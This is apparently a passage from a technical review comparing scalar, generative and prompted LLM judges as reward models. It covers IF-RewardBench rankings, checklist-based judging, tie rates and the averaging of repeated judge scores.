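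In the experiments, the generative process model's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller in domains with longer average solutions, with a correlation of −0.61 across the 14 domains. The correlations for the other three designs ranged from −0.06 to 0.40, too weak to distinguish from zero with only 14 data points.

Label quality matters because Llama-3.1-70B labelled the steps in the MMLU-Pro solutions automatically, and people hadn't checked them. When the team deliberately corrupted step labels in mathematics, the scalar process model lost accuracy quickly, while the generative process model was more robust. On MMLU-Pro, however, the generative process model lost much of its training data to filtering. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote the checks used to train both generative models, and the team kept a check only if its verdicts matched the labels. This filter kept 51 percent of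 the whole-solution checks but only 28 percent of the step-by-step checks, which needed many matches rather than one, and it mostly removed long solutions. A looser filter kept 46 percent of the step-by-step checks but improved the process model's accuracy by only 0.6 points, so filtering explains little of its 6-point deficit.

These findings explain why outcome models beat process models. They don't explain as well why the generative outcome model beat the scalar one, since both judge the solution as a whole. One possible reason is that the generative model can work through the problem in writing before it answers. But it also trained on 171,780 checks written by QwQ-32B, while the scalar model trained only on labels, and it averages ten checks for every score, at over a hundred times the scalar model's running time. The study can't separate these effects, but it shows that a developer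 with an answer key and a strong model to write checks can get a better judge from the same base by training it to write checks of its own.

### Choosing answers that meet hard constraints

MMLU-Pro does not test word limits or forbidden letters. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful experiment on such constraints in *PaTaRM*. They trained scalar and generative models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same preference pairs. Their generative model scores one response at a time. It writes a list of criteria, some general and some specific to the question, then judges the response against them.

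Preference pairs don't contain scores for single responses, so the training signal comes from comparisons. The model judges each response in a pair several times. A judgment of the better response is rewarded if its score is above the worse response's average, and a judgment of the worse response is rewarded if its score is below the better response's average. For example, if the worse response averages 6, judgments that score the better response 7 or 8 are rewarded, but a judgment that scores it 5 is not.

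The team then had each reward model choose one of eight responses to each of the 541 IFEval prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the chosen response met every constraint.

| Selection by | Responses from GPT-4o mini | Responses from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 78.7 | 66.5 |
| Scalar, 8B | 80.4 | 76.5 |
| Generative, 8B | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Scalar, 14B | 80.6 | 75.4 |
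| Generative, 14B | 81.2 | 78.6 |

With responses from GPT-4o mini, the 8B scalar model beat its generative counterpart by three prompts, and the 14B scalar model lost by three. With responses from Qwen3-4B, the generative models led by 11 and 17 prompts. Even the 17-prompt lead would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 75 prompts on which one model's choice succeeded and the other's failed. The scalar models gained 9 to 10 points over random choice, out of a possible 12. Some of that gain may have little to do with checking constraints, because the team capped responses at 1,024 tokens and a scorer could improve by avoiding answers that had been cut off.

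Parameter count made no consistent difference either. On Qwen3-4B responses, increasing the size from 8 to 14 billion parameters left the generative model's result unchanged and lowered the scalar model's by a point.

Style had a larger effect here than in the constraint test. Jian and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B as an ordinary prompted judge, so this is a rare comparison of all three types of scorer on one base model.

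| Version of Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 78.1 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 62.8 |
| Scalar | 86.3 | 70.3 | 84.6 | 56.2 |
| Trained generative | 84.3 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 74.7 |

Scalar training improved the RewardBench score by 8 points but made the model worse than its untrained base on the hard RM-Bench comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer. Generative training on the same pairs improved both scores. The 14B models showed the same pattern. Most of the pairs came from Skywork's older datasets, though, and its newer data greatly reduced the bias towards style in scalar models. Writing a judgment may make a model less likely to learn biases from its training pairs, which would most help developers who can't afford to clean their data.

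The generative models again had advantages beyond the shared pairs. They were also fine-tuned on written judgments in a separate stage, and they scored responses using explicit criteria, whereas the scalar models received only the prompt and the response.

### A 2026 test with human explanations

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *RRC* with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained both types of reward model on the same 40,500 labelled preferences in HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset that includes people's written reasons for their choices. The generative model was also trained on those reasons, while the scalar model was trained only on which response was better. With the 3B base, the generative model was clearly more accurate on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

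The advantage mostly vanished when the team used the models as rewards in reinforcement learning. To get a number from the generative model, they had it compare each response with a reference answer and took the probability of the verdict token. That probability is usually close to 0 or 1 once the model has written out its argument, so it is a poor measure of how much better one response is. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, the policy's score fell from 55.4 percent before reinforcement learning to 52.7 with the 8B scalar model and 51.4 with the 8B generative model.

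Using the generative model only to rank responses worked better. The team compared the policy's responses with each other and rewarded each one for the number of comparisons it won. For the Moon question, A would get 2 points for beating B and C, C would get 1 for beating B, and B would get none. With eight votes per comparison, the same 8B generative model brought the policy to 57.3 percent on MMLU-Redux. The 5.9-point difference between the two generative results came from how the team turned verdicts into rewards, since the reward model's weights were the same.

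## IF-RewardBench: ranking responses to instructions with several constraints

IF-RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues released in March 2026, tests how well models rank several responses to an instruction with several constraints. It has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 responses from 16 language models. Precise IF adds one constraint to each prompt and tests only whether models pick the response that meets it. But real instructions often contain several requirements, and training with GRPO uses the scores of all the responses in a group.

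### How the benchmark decides which response is better

Of the 842 instructions, 393 stand alone, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, and 247 include a system prompt. The constraints range from word counts and JSON format to writing in the style of magical realism or playing Churchill. Some are conditional, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. All the responses to a given instruction come from the same model, which limits differences in general writing quality between them.

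Language models drafted a checklist of the constraints in each instruction, and people corrected it. Two annotators then marked whether each response followed each constraint. They agreed on 92 percent of the marks, and a third person settled the rest. When a source benchmark came with checking scripts, those scripts marked the responses instead.

One response counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Suppose the Moon question now has three constraints, and four responses meet them as follows:

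| Response | At most 20 words | One sentence | Mentions the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q | Yes | Yes | No |
| R | No | Yes | Yes |
| S | No | Yes | No |

P is better than the other three, and Q and R are both better than S. Q and R each meet a constraint that the other breaks, so the benchmark records no preference between them.

Annotators then reviewed every preference and dropped the doubtful ones, such as pairs where the losing response was better written, or where both responses broke a constraint and the losing response broke it less badly. About 71 percent of the preferences remained, or roughly 11 per instruction. The better response is longer in 49 percent of them, so a scorer can't do well just by favouring length.

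### Measuring a ranking with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well a scorer's ranking agrees with these preferences. In its simplest form,

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all recorded pairs.

The Moon example has five recorded pairs. If a scorer ranks the responses Q, P, R, S, it gets four pairs right and wrongly puts Q above P, so τ = (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one averages 0, and a fully reversed one scores −1. Without ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.6 means that 80 percent of pairs are in the right order.

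A tied pair counts as neither right nor wrong. Suppose a judge overlooks the word limit and passes all four responses on it. P and R then both meet three constraints, and Q and S both meet two. The judge gets three pairs right and ties the other two, which gives 3/5 = 0.6. Wen and colleagues use a variant, τ_b, that partly compensates for ties. For these five pairs, it would divide by √(5 × 3) instead of 5 and give 0.77.

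### Strong judges lead, but an 8B scalar model beats some larger ones

The table shows τ when the scorers had no checklist. "Average" is the mean of the three instruction types.

| Scorer | Type | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Prompted judge | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | Prompted judge | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 | 0.456 |
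| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted judge | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.288 |
| GLM-4.6 | Prompted judge | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.189 | 0.270 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Prompted judge | 0.189 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | Scalar | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 | 0.124 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5-72B | Trained generative | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
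| RRM-32B | Trained generative | 0.144 | 0.069 | 0.004 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted judge | 0.098 | 0.127 | −0.062 | 0.054 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Trained generative | 0.114 | 0.075 | −0.032 | 0.052 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Prompted judge | 0.052 | 0.097 | −0.003 | 0.048 |

Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.513, which means it put about 76 percent of pairs in the right order. The Skywork model had the highest score of any scalar or trained generative model in the test, but that score was only 0.133, or about 57 percent of pairs. A strong general model is clearly the better choice for ranking responses to complicated instructions.

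The 8B Skywork model ranks above two weak general models used as judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, and above two trained generative models with 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues give no margins of error. If τ varies between instructions with a standard deviation of about 0.5, a gap between two models has to exceed roughly 0.05 to be reliable. Skywork's lead over Llama-3.3-70B is well above that threshold, but its lead over RRM-32B is only just above it and comes mostly from the multi-turn instructions.

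The conditions favoured the prompted judges, which compared every pair of responses using a prompt that prioritised instruction-following. With seven responses, a judge compares each one with the six others, while a scalar model scores each response once, on its own. The extra comparisons may have widened the gap between Gemini and Skywork, but they can't explain why Skywork beat Llama-3.3-70B, which also made them.

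Newer judges have done well without being especially large. Chen and colleagues measured 0.411 for Qwen3.5-27B, above the 0.288 of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. With their Skill-RM procedure, which gives the judge resources for checking, the same 27B model reached 0.524, level with Gemini-3-Flash. It still trailed Gemini on system prompts, scoring 0.413 against Gemini's 0.489.

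Chen and colleagues' results also show that scores on general reward benchmarks do little to predict this skill. The Skywork model averaged 85.6 percent across RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the plain Qwen3.5-27B judge averaged 83.9 percent. On IF-RewardBench, the same judge's τ is three times Skywork's.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Fifty of the system-prompt instructions come from IHEval, a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user often make incompatible demands. In one case, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, but the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks on why Algiers is the best place for a holiday. The labels rank the response that obeys the system prompt higher, because developers use system prompts to set rules that users shouldn't be able to override.

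Most scorers preferred the response that obeyed the user. On these 50 instructions, Skywork's τ was −0.489 and GLM-4.6's was −0.568, much worse than random ranking. Only GPT-5-mini (0.211) and Gemini-3-Flash (0.161) scored above zero. In the Algiers example, GLM-4.6's stated reason was that the user's latest and more specific instruction should usually take priority.

The judging prompt didn't specify which side should win, so these scores partly measure whether a model's preferences already match the benchmark's convention. Adding a sentence to the prompt that specifies this might fix the problem for a judge, but Wen and colleagues didn't try it.

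But the conflicts don't explain Skywork's low average. If the system-prompt score is a plain average over instructions, leaving out these 50 instructions raises Skywork's score from 0.04 to about 0.17 and Gemini-3-Flash's from 0.49 to about 0.57. The gap between their overall averages hardly changes.

### Giving the judge a checklist

In a second test, each general model received the human-corrected checklist and one response, then explained and marked every constraint in a single pass. The response's score was the share of constraints marked as followed. For the human baseline, new annotators and inspectors repeated the original marking procedure.

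| Judge | τ without checklist | τ with checklist | F1, followed constraints | F1, violated constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 0.755 | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | – | 0.609 | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 | 0.901 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 0.519 | 0.897 | 0.628 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
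| Qwen-3-32B | 0.129 | 0.285 | 0.853 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.054 | 0.238 | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.048 | 0.181 | 0.840 | 0.251 |

Every judge in the table that was tested both with and without the checklist scored higher with it, and the weaker judges mostly gained more. Without the checklist, Llama-3.3-70B had to identify the constraints itself and scored 0.054, below the 0.133 of Skywork, a small scalar model. With the checklist, Llama scored 0.238.

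Some of the gain comes from cases where the system prompt and the user conflict. In the paper's examples, the checklist contains only the system prompt's requirements, so the judge doesn't have to decide which takes priority. A developer would also need a checklist for every new instruction, but a language model can apparently write them well. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write checklists, and people who inspected 1,000 test cases judged 97.5 percent of the lists entirely correct. Judging correctly whether a response meets each constraint is much harder than writing the list.

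### Missed violations

The F1 scores show where judges mark constraints incorrectly. For violated constraints, precision is the share of a judge's reported violations that are real, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge reports. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low.

Responses follow 74.6 percent of the constraints in the benchmark, so a high F1 on followed constraints is easy to get. A judge that marked every constraint as followed would have a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.85 on followed constraints and zero on violated ones. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B score no better than this judge on followed constraints.

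The two F1 scores also give a rough estimate of recall. If they came from one pooled count of all constraints, Gemini-3-Pro would find about 60 percent of the violations and Llama-3.3-70B about 25 percent, compared with 68 percent for the human baseline. The true figures may differ because Wen and colleagues calculated F1 separately for each example, but the pattern suggests that these judges miss more violations than they falsely report.

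Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *MCJudgeBench*, which tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their annotators labelled 653 constraints as met, partly met or unmet, and 85 percent were met. Judges that performed well overall did not always reliably detect the rarer partly met and unmet constraints.

Results from *SEQUOR* (2026) seem to show the opposite. For each constraint, language models wrote one answer meant to obey it and one meant to break it. All four judges tested were better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance. The results probably differ because the violations in *SEQUOR* were more obvious. An answer written to break a rule is likely to break it plainly, while most violations in IF-RewardBench are accidental and occur in responses that follow the other constraints.

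Judges can also differ greatly in leniency. In *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three judges marked the same responses against full checklists without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4o marked 80 percent of the constraints as met, while GPT-5.1 marked only 55 percent. A response's checklist score may therefore depend more on the choice of judge than on the response.

Judges in IF-RewardBench generally did better on numerical and format constraints than on style or staying in a role or situation, where they were also furthest behind the human baseline. They did worse on conditional constraints and sequences of tasks than on constraints that all applied at once. Accuracy fell as instructions contained more constraints, and when stronger models had written the responses. A judge that works well on a weak policy may therefore become less reliable as training improves the policy.

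RubricEval's results on format constraints are less favourable to judges. Three of the four judges in its breakdown scored below their own average on these constraints, though only GPT-4o was more than two points below. Its developers had discarded the cases that judges found easy, so the remaining formats may have been unusually awkward.

### Reasoning, voting and one constraint at a time

GLM-4.6's τ with a checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284 when the team switched off its long reasoning. Qwen-3-32B's fell less, from 0.285 to 0.253. A majority vote over five judgments raised τ to 0.484 for GLM-4.6 but only to 0.296 for Qwen-3-32B. With a checklist, neither model improved further with seven or nine votes.

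IF-RewardBench may underestimate what some judges can do, because they had to mark the whole checklist in one pass. Pan and colleagues compared this method with asking about each constraint in a separate call. When judges wrote out their reasoning under both methods, separate calls raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on followed and violated constraints) from 70.4 to 82.2 percent, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 69.9 to 77.4 percent.

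Those gains are probably larger than a developer would see on ordinary constraints. Pan and colleagues built RubricEval from constraints on which four judges disagreed when marking full checklists in one pass, which selects cases where one-pass marking is unreliable. The same four judges also produced the labels for the easier part of the benchmark by answering about one constraint at a time, so that method is scored partly against its own answers.

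*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge write and run code suited to each response before marking a constraint. For example, if every title must contain eight words, the judge can identify the titles and use Python to count the words. On IF-RewardBench's checklist test, this raised τ from 0.512 to 0.558 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.351 to 0.461 for Qwen3-32B. Rules alone gave GPT-OSS-120B only 0.388, because code can't easily find titles when their format varies between responses.

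The same judges scored differently in the two papers even when they didn't write code. QwQ-32B had a τ of 0.356 in the original test and 0.494 as the plain judge in ScopeIF, a bigger difference than the 0.038 it gained from writing code. This makes τ values from different papers hard to compare, even on the same benchmark.

Training can also improve checklist judging. IF-CRITIC is a generative model trained on critiques in which DeepSeek-R1 explained and judged each constraint on a checklist. Two other models checked the critiques, and Python scripts supplied counts for length constraints. IF-CRITIC marks a whole checklist in one pass, and it beat Gemini-3-Pro across four tests of instruction-following judges. So RRM-32B and RM-R1 may have done poorly on IF-RewardBench because of their training data, since neither specializes in checking constraints.

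### Why the same Skywork model scores 66 percent on Precise IF

The Skywork model that orders only 57 percent of pairs correctly on IF-RewardBench scored 66.3 percent on Precise IF in Malik and colleagues' results, and 64.4 percent when Wen and colleagues reran the test. They also tested the models on the Tsinghua team's IFBench and on LLMBar-Adversarial, whose pairs are designed to lead a judge to prefer a response that departs from the instruction.

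| Scorer | Precise IF (chance 25%) | Tsinghua IFBench (chance 50%) | LLMBar-Adversarial (chance 50%) | IF-RewardBench (τ, no checklist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.4 | 80.2 | 88.7 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 88.1 | 0.288 |
| GLM-4.6 | 51.3 | 61.7 | 86.8 | 0.270 |
| Skywork, 8B scalar | 64.4 | 62.8 | 88.1 | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 38.8 | 59.9 | 81.5 | 0.124 |
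| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 | 62.4 | 83.1 | 0.054 |

Skywork beats GLM-4.6 by 13 points on Precise IF, but its τ on IF-RewardBench is half of GLM-4.6's. The different scales don't explain this. To pick the right response out of four, a scorer must rank it above the other three. If those three comparisons were independent, Skywork would have to get each one right about 86 percent of the time to score 64.4 on Precise IF, since 0.86³ ≈ 0.64.

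System prompts and earlier turns explain little of the drop. Skywork's τ is only 0.153 on single-turn instructions, which means it orders about 58 percent of pairs correctly, and it does slightly better on multi-turn instructions.

Having to rank a whole set of responses doesn't seem to be the main cause either. On the Tsinghua benchmark, a model only has to pick the better of two responses, but the instructions have at least three added constraints, and Skywork scores 62.8 percent. That is much closer to its result on IF-RewardBench than to the 86 percent implied by Precise IF.

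The number and type of constraints therefore look like the best explanation. In Precise IF, the right response differs from the others on one constraint that code can check. IF-RewardBench instructions have five constraints on average, some about style or role, and two responses may differ on only one. A scalar model has to detect that difference in a single pass and give it enough weight in a single score. The benchmarks differ in both the number and type of constraints, so comparing them can't show which matters more.

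Skywork's Precise IF score is also unusually high for its training data, since the Qwen3-8B model trained on the same pairs scored only about 50 percent. A developer whose prompts contain one simple format rule could reasonably rely on the Precise IF result, but IF-RewardBench is the better guide for a long system prompt with many rules.

### How much a better ranking improves the chosen answer

Wen and colleagues also used the scorers for best-of-N selection. They generated eight responses to each of 300 new instructions from a chat platform and had people check how many constraints the chosen response met.

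| Scorer | Constraints met, no checklist (%) | Constraints met, with checklist (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.7 | 83.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Skywork, 8B scalar | 81.7 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 81.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B had a τ of zero without a checklist, so its 79.6 percent is probably close to what random selection would give. On that assumption, Skywork did better than random selection by about 2 percentage points and Gemini-3-Flash by about 6. These gaps are much smaller than the differences in τ suggest. Best-of-N needs only one good response, and several of the eight may be equally good.

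The checklist improved the strong judges' rankings on IF-RewardBench, but here it slightly worsened their choices. Ties are a likely reason. An instruction with five constraints allows only six checklist scores, so several of the eight responses can easily share the highest one. When responses tied, Wen and colleagues used their average quality. Comparing all 28 pairs of responses, by contrast, usually leaves a single winner.

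## Ties and random variation in prompted judges' scores

Checklist scores often tie, but so do ratings on much finer scales. A scale from 0 to 100 allows 101 scores, but judges use few of them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, without writing an explanation. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values and gave both answers the same score in 67 percent of pairs.

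The answers were hard to tell apart. Llama-3.3-70B wrote three of the four, one of them under a different system prompt, and a larger Llama model wrote the fourth. Landesberg took each answer's reference quality score, between 0 and 1, from an earlier data release. These scores are only a proxy for true quality, but they tied in just 16 percent of pairs.

### Why a correlation of 0.47 was not enough

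Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider good enough. But picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21 percent of the possible improvement. Landesberg calls this share the recovery:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

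In the paper's example, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first, while a random pick averages 0.74, so the largest possible gain over random is 0.16. Recovery is the share of that gain a judge achieves. If the judge gives all four answers the same score, the pick is random and recovery is zero on average. If it gives the first two the same score and the others lower scores, the pick averages 0.80 and recovery is 37 percent.

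The overall correlation hides this problem because some prompts get better answers from every model. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

These figures imply that differences between answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation. If GPT-5 had given all four answers its average score for the prompt, the correlation would have been about 0.48, but every prompt would have been a four-way tie and recovery would have been zero.

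Easy comparisons make a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82 and the recovery to 67 percent, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good answers apart. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, where three of the four answers are wrong, only 19 percent of pairs tied and the recovery was 87 percent.

Recovery also varied widely between judges. On 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts, it was 69 percent for GPT-5.2, 48 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 44 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, 24 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, had about twice the recovery that GPT-5 had on the full set.

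Scalar models rarely produce ties because they output decimals. *IdeaReward* (2026) tested 21 scorers on research ideas and found that judges restricted to whole-number ratings often gave exact ties in more than 40 to 60 percent of pairs. Its own trained reward models tied in about 1 percent or less. A low tie rate alone is not evidence of accuracy, because the model may give the higher score to the wrong option.

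### What pairwise comparison recovered

Landesberg next checked whether GPT-5 could distinguish the answers it had scored equally. For each of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 received both answers together and could choose either one or a tie.

| Method | Pairs tied (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8 | 21.1 |
| Pairwise comparison | 3.9 | 61.2 |

In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed. GPT-5 chose a winner in 98 percent of these and was right 78.5 percent of the time, so it had often detected a difference that its scores didn't reflect. The pairs included 500 easy ones with an unhelpful answer, which raised the recovery of both methods.

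The advantage of pairwise comparison is less certain with four answers. Combining the available pairwise verdicts raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 percent on 3,741 prompts, but almost none of these prompts had verdicts for all six pairs. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons, recovery was lower than with separate scores, falling from 26.2 to 12.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8 to 68.6 percent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

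These samples are small, and GPT-5 did far better on the 40 prompts than on the full set when it scored answers separately. Ties probably lowered its accuracy only slightly on those prompts, so pairwise comparison had less room to improve it. Developers should therefore test both methods on the number and kind of answers their system will compare.

### Averaging eight scores on RewardBench 2

Another way to break ties is to have the judge score each answer several times and average the scores. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on every domain of RewardBench 2 except Ties. The judges wrote a short explanation of each answer and then rated it from 1 to 10.

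Lail and Markham also added one sentence to the judging prompt for each domain, and fixed the wording before collecting any results. For Factuality, they told the judge to focus on correct information and the absence of false claims. For Precise IF, they told it to check every explicit constraint and formatting requirement. A developer whose users ask mixed questions would first have to work out which sentence applies to each question.

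| Judge | Scores per answer | Added sentence | Factuality | Precise IF | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 76.4 | 34.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 77.9 | 32.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 86.7 | 44.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 89.1 | 48.8 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | Yes | 87.1 | 59.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 85.5 | 41.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | No | 82.5 | 64.4 | 1.3 |
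| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 86.1 | 68.1 | 1.3 |

With both changes, GPT-5.4's scores rose by almost 13 points on Factuality and 15 on Precise IF, at 5.3 times the cost. Most of the improvement came from averaging. The added sentence made little difference to these two scores when GPT-5.4 rated each answer only once.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, beat GPT-5.4 by 19 points on Precise IF at about a quarter of the cost. This gap is well outside the sampling error, while GPT-5.4's 3-point lead on Factuality is within it. Haiku scored about the same as the 8B Skywork scalar model, which scored 84.6 and 66.2 percent in a single pass.

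Getting eight scores from GPT-5.4 cost five times as much as getting one, because the provider charged for the prompt only once but for all eight written judgments. The ratio implies that the written judgment accounted for about 57 percent of the cost of a single score. If a provider charged for the prompt every time, eight scores would cost eight times as much as one.

### Why averaging works

A judge asked to rate the same answer twice may give it an 8 the first time and a 7 the second. Suppose it rates Moon answers A and C with these probabilities:

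| Answer | Rating of 7 | Rating of 8 | Rating of 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true, within the limit) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| C (true, too long) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.7 |

With one rating each, A wins 47 percent of the time, C wins 17 percent, and they tie in the other 36 percent. With the average of eight independent ratings each, A wins about 84 percent of the time and ties fall to about 7 percent. Averaging reduces the random variation that obscures the judge's slight preference for A, but it doesn't make the judge better at assessing word limits.

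The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so the first few ratings help most. GPT-5.4's accuracy across the five domains rose from 71.7 percent with one score to 78.4 percent with three and 81.5 percent with eight. As with DeepSeek-GRM's repeated judgments, averaging can't correct an error that the judge makes consistently.

A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can get a similar effect from a single call. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the most likely one. On the first RewardBench, when the judges rated each answer without giving an explanation, this raised accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

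A finer scale did not reliably reduce ties. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, ties between the most likely ratings fell from 35 to 24 percent for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17 to 20 percent for GPT-4o. Asking for an explanation first concentrated the probability on fewer ratings, which made the weighted average less informative. Many commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities, so their customers have to pay for repeated ratings instead.

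### Why scores vary at temperature 0

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. GPT-5.4's ratings for the same prompt varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable token. Averaging eight ratings instead of using one raised its score from 72.5 percent to 77.1 percent, which would not have happened if the ratings were identical.

Lail and Markham think the variation probably comes from rounding in the graphics processors that run the model. These chips round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the explanation may then differ too.

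Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also found that verdicts varied at temperature 0. They repeated each comparison three to five times with 17 judges. On JudgeBench, an average of 5 percent of verdicts differed from the same judge's majority verdict on that comparison.

Some randomness helps when a developer averages several ratings. With eight ratings, GPT-5.4 did better at temperature 1 (81.5 percent) than at temperature 0 (77.1 percent), because the more varied ratings gave a better estimate of its mean rating.

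### How counting ties as errors affects the gain

Lail and Markham counted every tie for the top score as an error. RewardBench 2 normally gives partial credit when the right answer shares the top score. Partial credit matches best-of-N selection, where breaking a tie at random sometimes picks the right answer.

The stricter rule lowers accuracy more for single scores than for averaged scores because single scores tie more often. GPT-5.4 gave tied scores on 20.4 percent of prompts with one score, 4.5 percent with eight, and 3.2 percent with eight scores and the added sentence. If each tie earned an average of 0.4 of a correct answer under the usual rule, accuracy would be 79.9 percent with one score and 83.3 percent with eight, so the gain from averaging would be 3.4 percentage points instead of 9.8.

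The 0.4 is an assumption, but a large part of the reported gain depends on the rule. Averaging also turned some ties into wrong choices, raising the share of prompts on which GPT-5.4 clearly preferred a wrong answer from 7.9 to 14.0 percent.

The effect on Precise IF may be even larger. The four answers to each prompt differ mainly in one constraint, so a judge that misses the violation is likely to give them the same score. The paper doesn't give tie rates by domain, but GPT-5.4's 34.0 percent is probably too low to compare directly with the scores Malik and colleagues published for other judges.

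### Spending the extra judgments only on hard cases

Lail and Markham also tried to save money by using GPT-5.4 mini first and adding GPT-5.4 when the smaller model's eight ratings of an answer varied a lot. This variation was a weak sign of error. Given one correct and one incorrect judgment, picking the one with more varied ratings identified the incorrect one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

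None of the three versions was worth using:

- Replacing only the most variable ratings with GPT-5.4's rarely changed which of the four answers won.
- Blending the two models' ratings scored 80.2 percent on held-out prompts at 6.1 times the baseline cost. Eight GPT-5.4 ratings alone scored 81.5 percent at 5.0 times the cost.
- Varying the number of GPT-5.4 ratings scored 74.9 percent at 1.6 times the cost, while eight ratings from the mini model scored 79.2 percent at 1.2 times.

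Showing the judge an example answer with its score didn't help either once it was averaging eight ratings.

Landesberg found a similar problem with the gap between the two highest scores, which was almost always zero and so could not identify the prompts that most needed a better judgment. Asking the judge for a 95 percent confidence interval around each score worked better. Checking the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals achieved 26 percent of the best possible improvement over choosing prompts at random.

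### Results with reasoning switched on

Lail and Markham switched off the models' long reasoning in every run, although the judges still wrote short explanations. They suggest that reasoning might reduce random variation, which could make averaging less useful. Other studies from 2026 tested judges with reasoning on and found mixed results.

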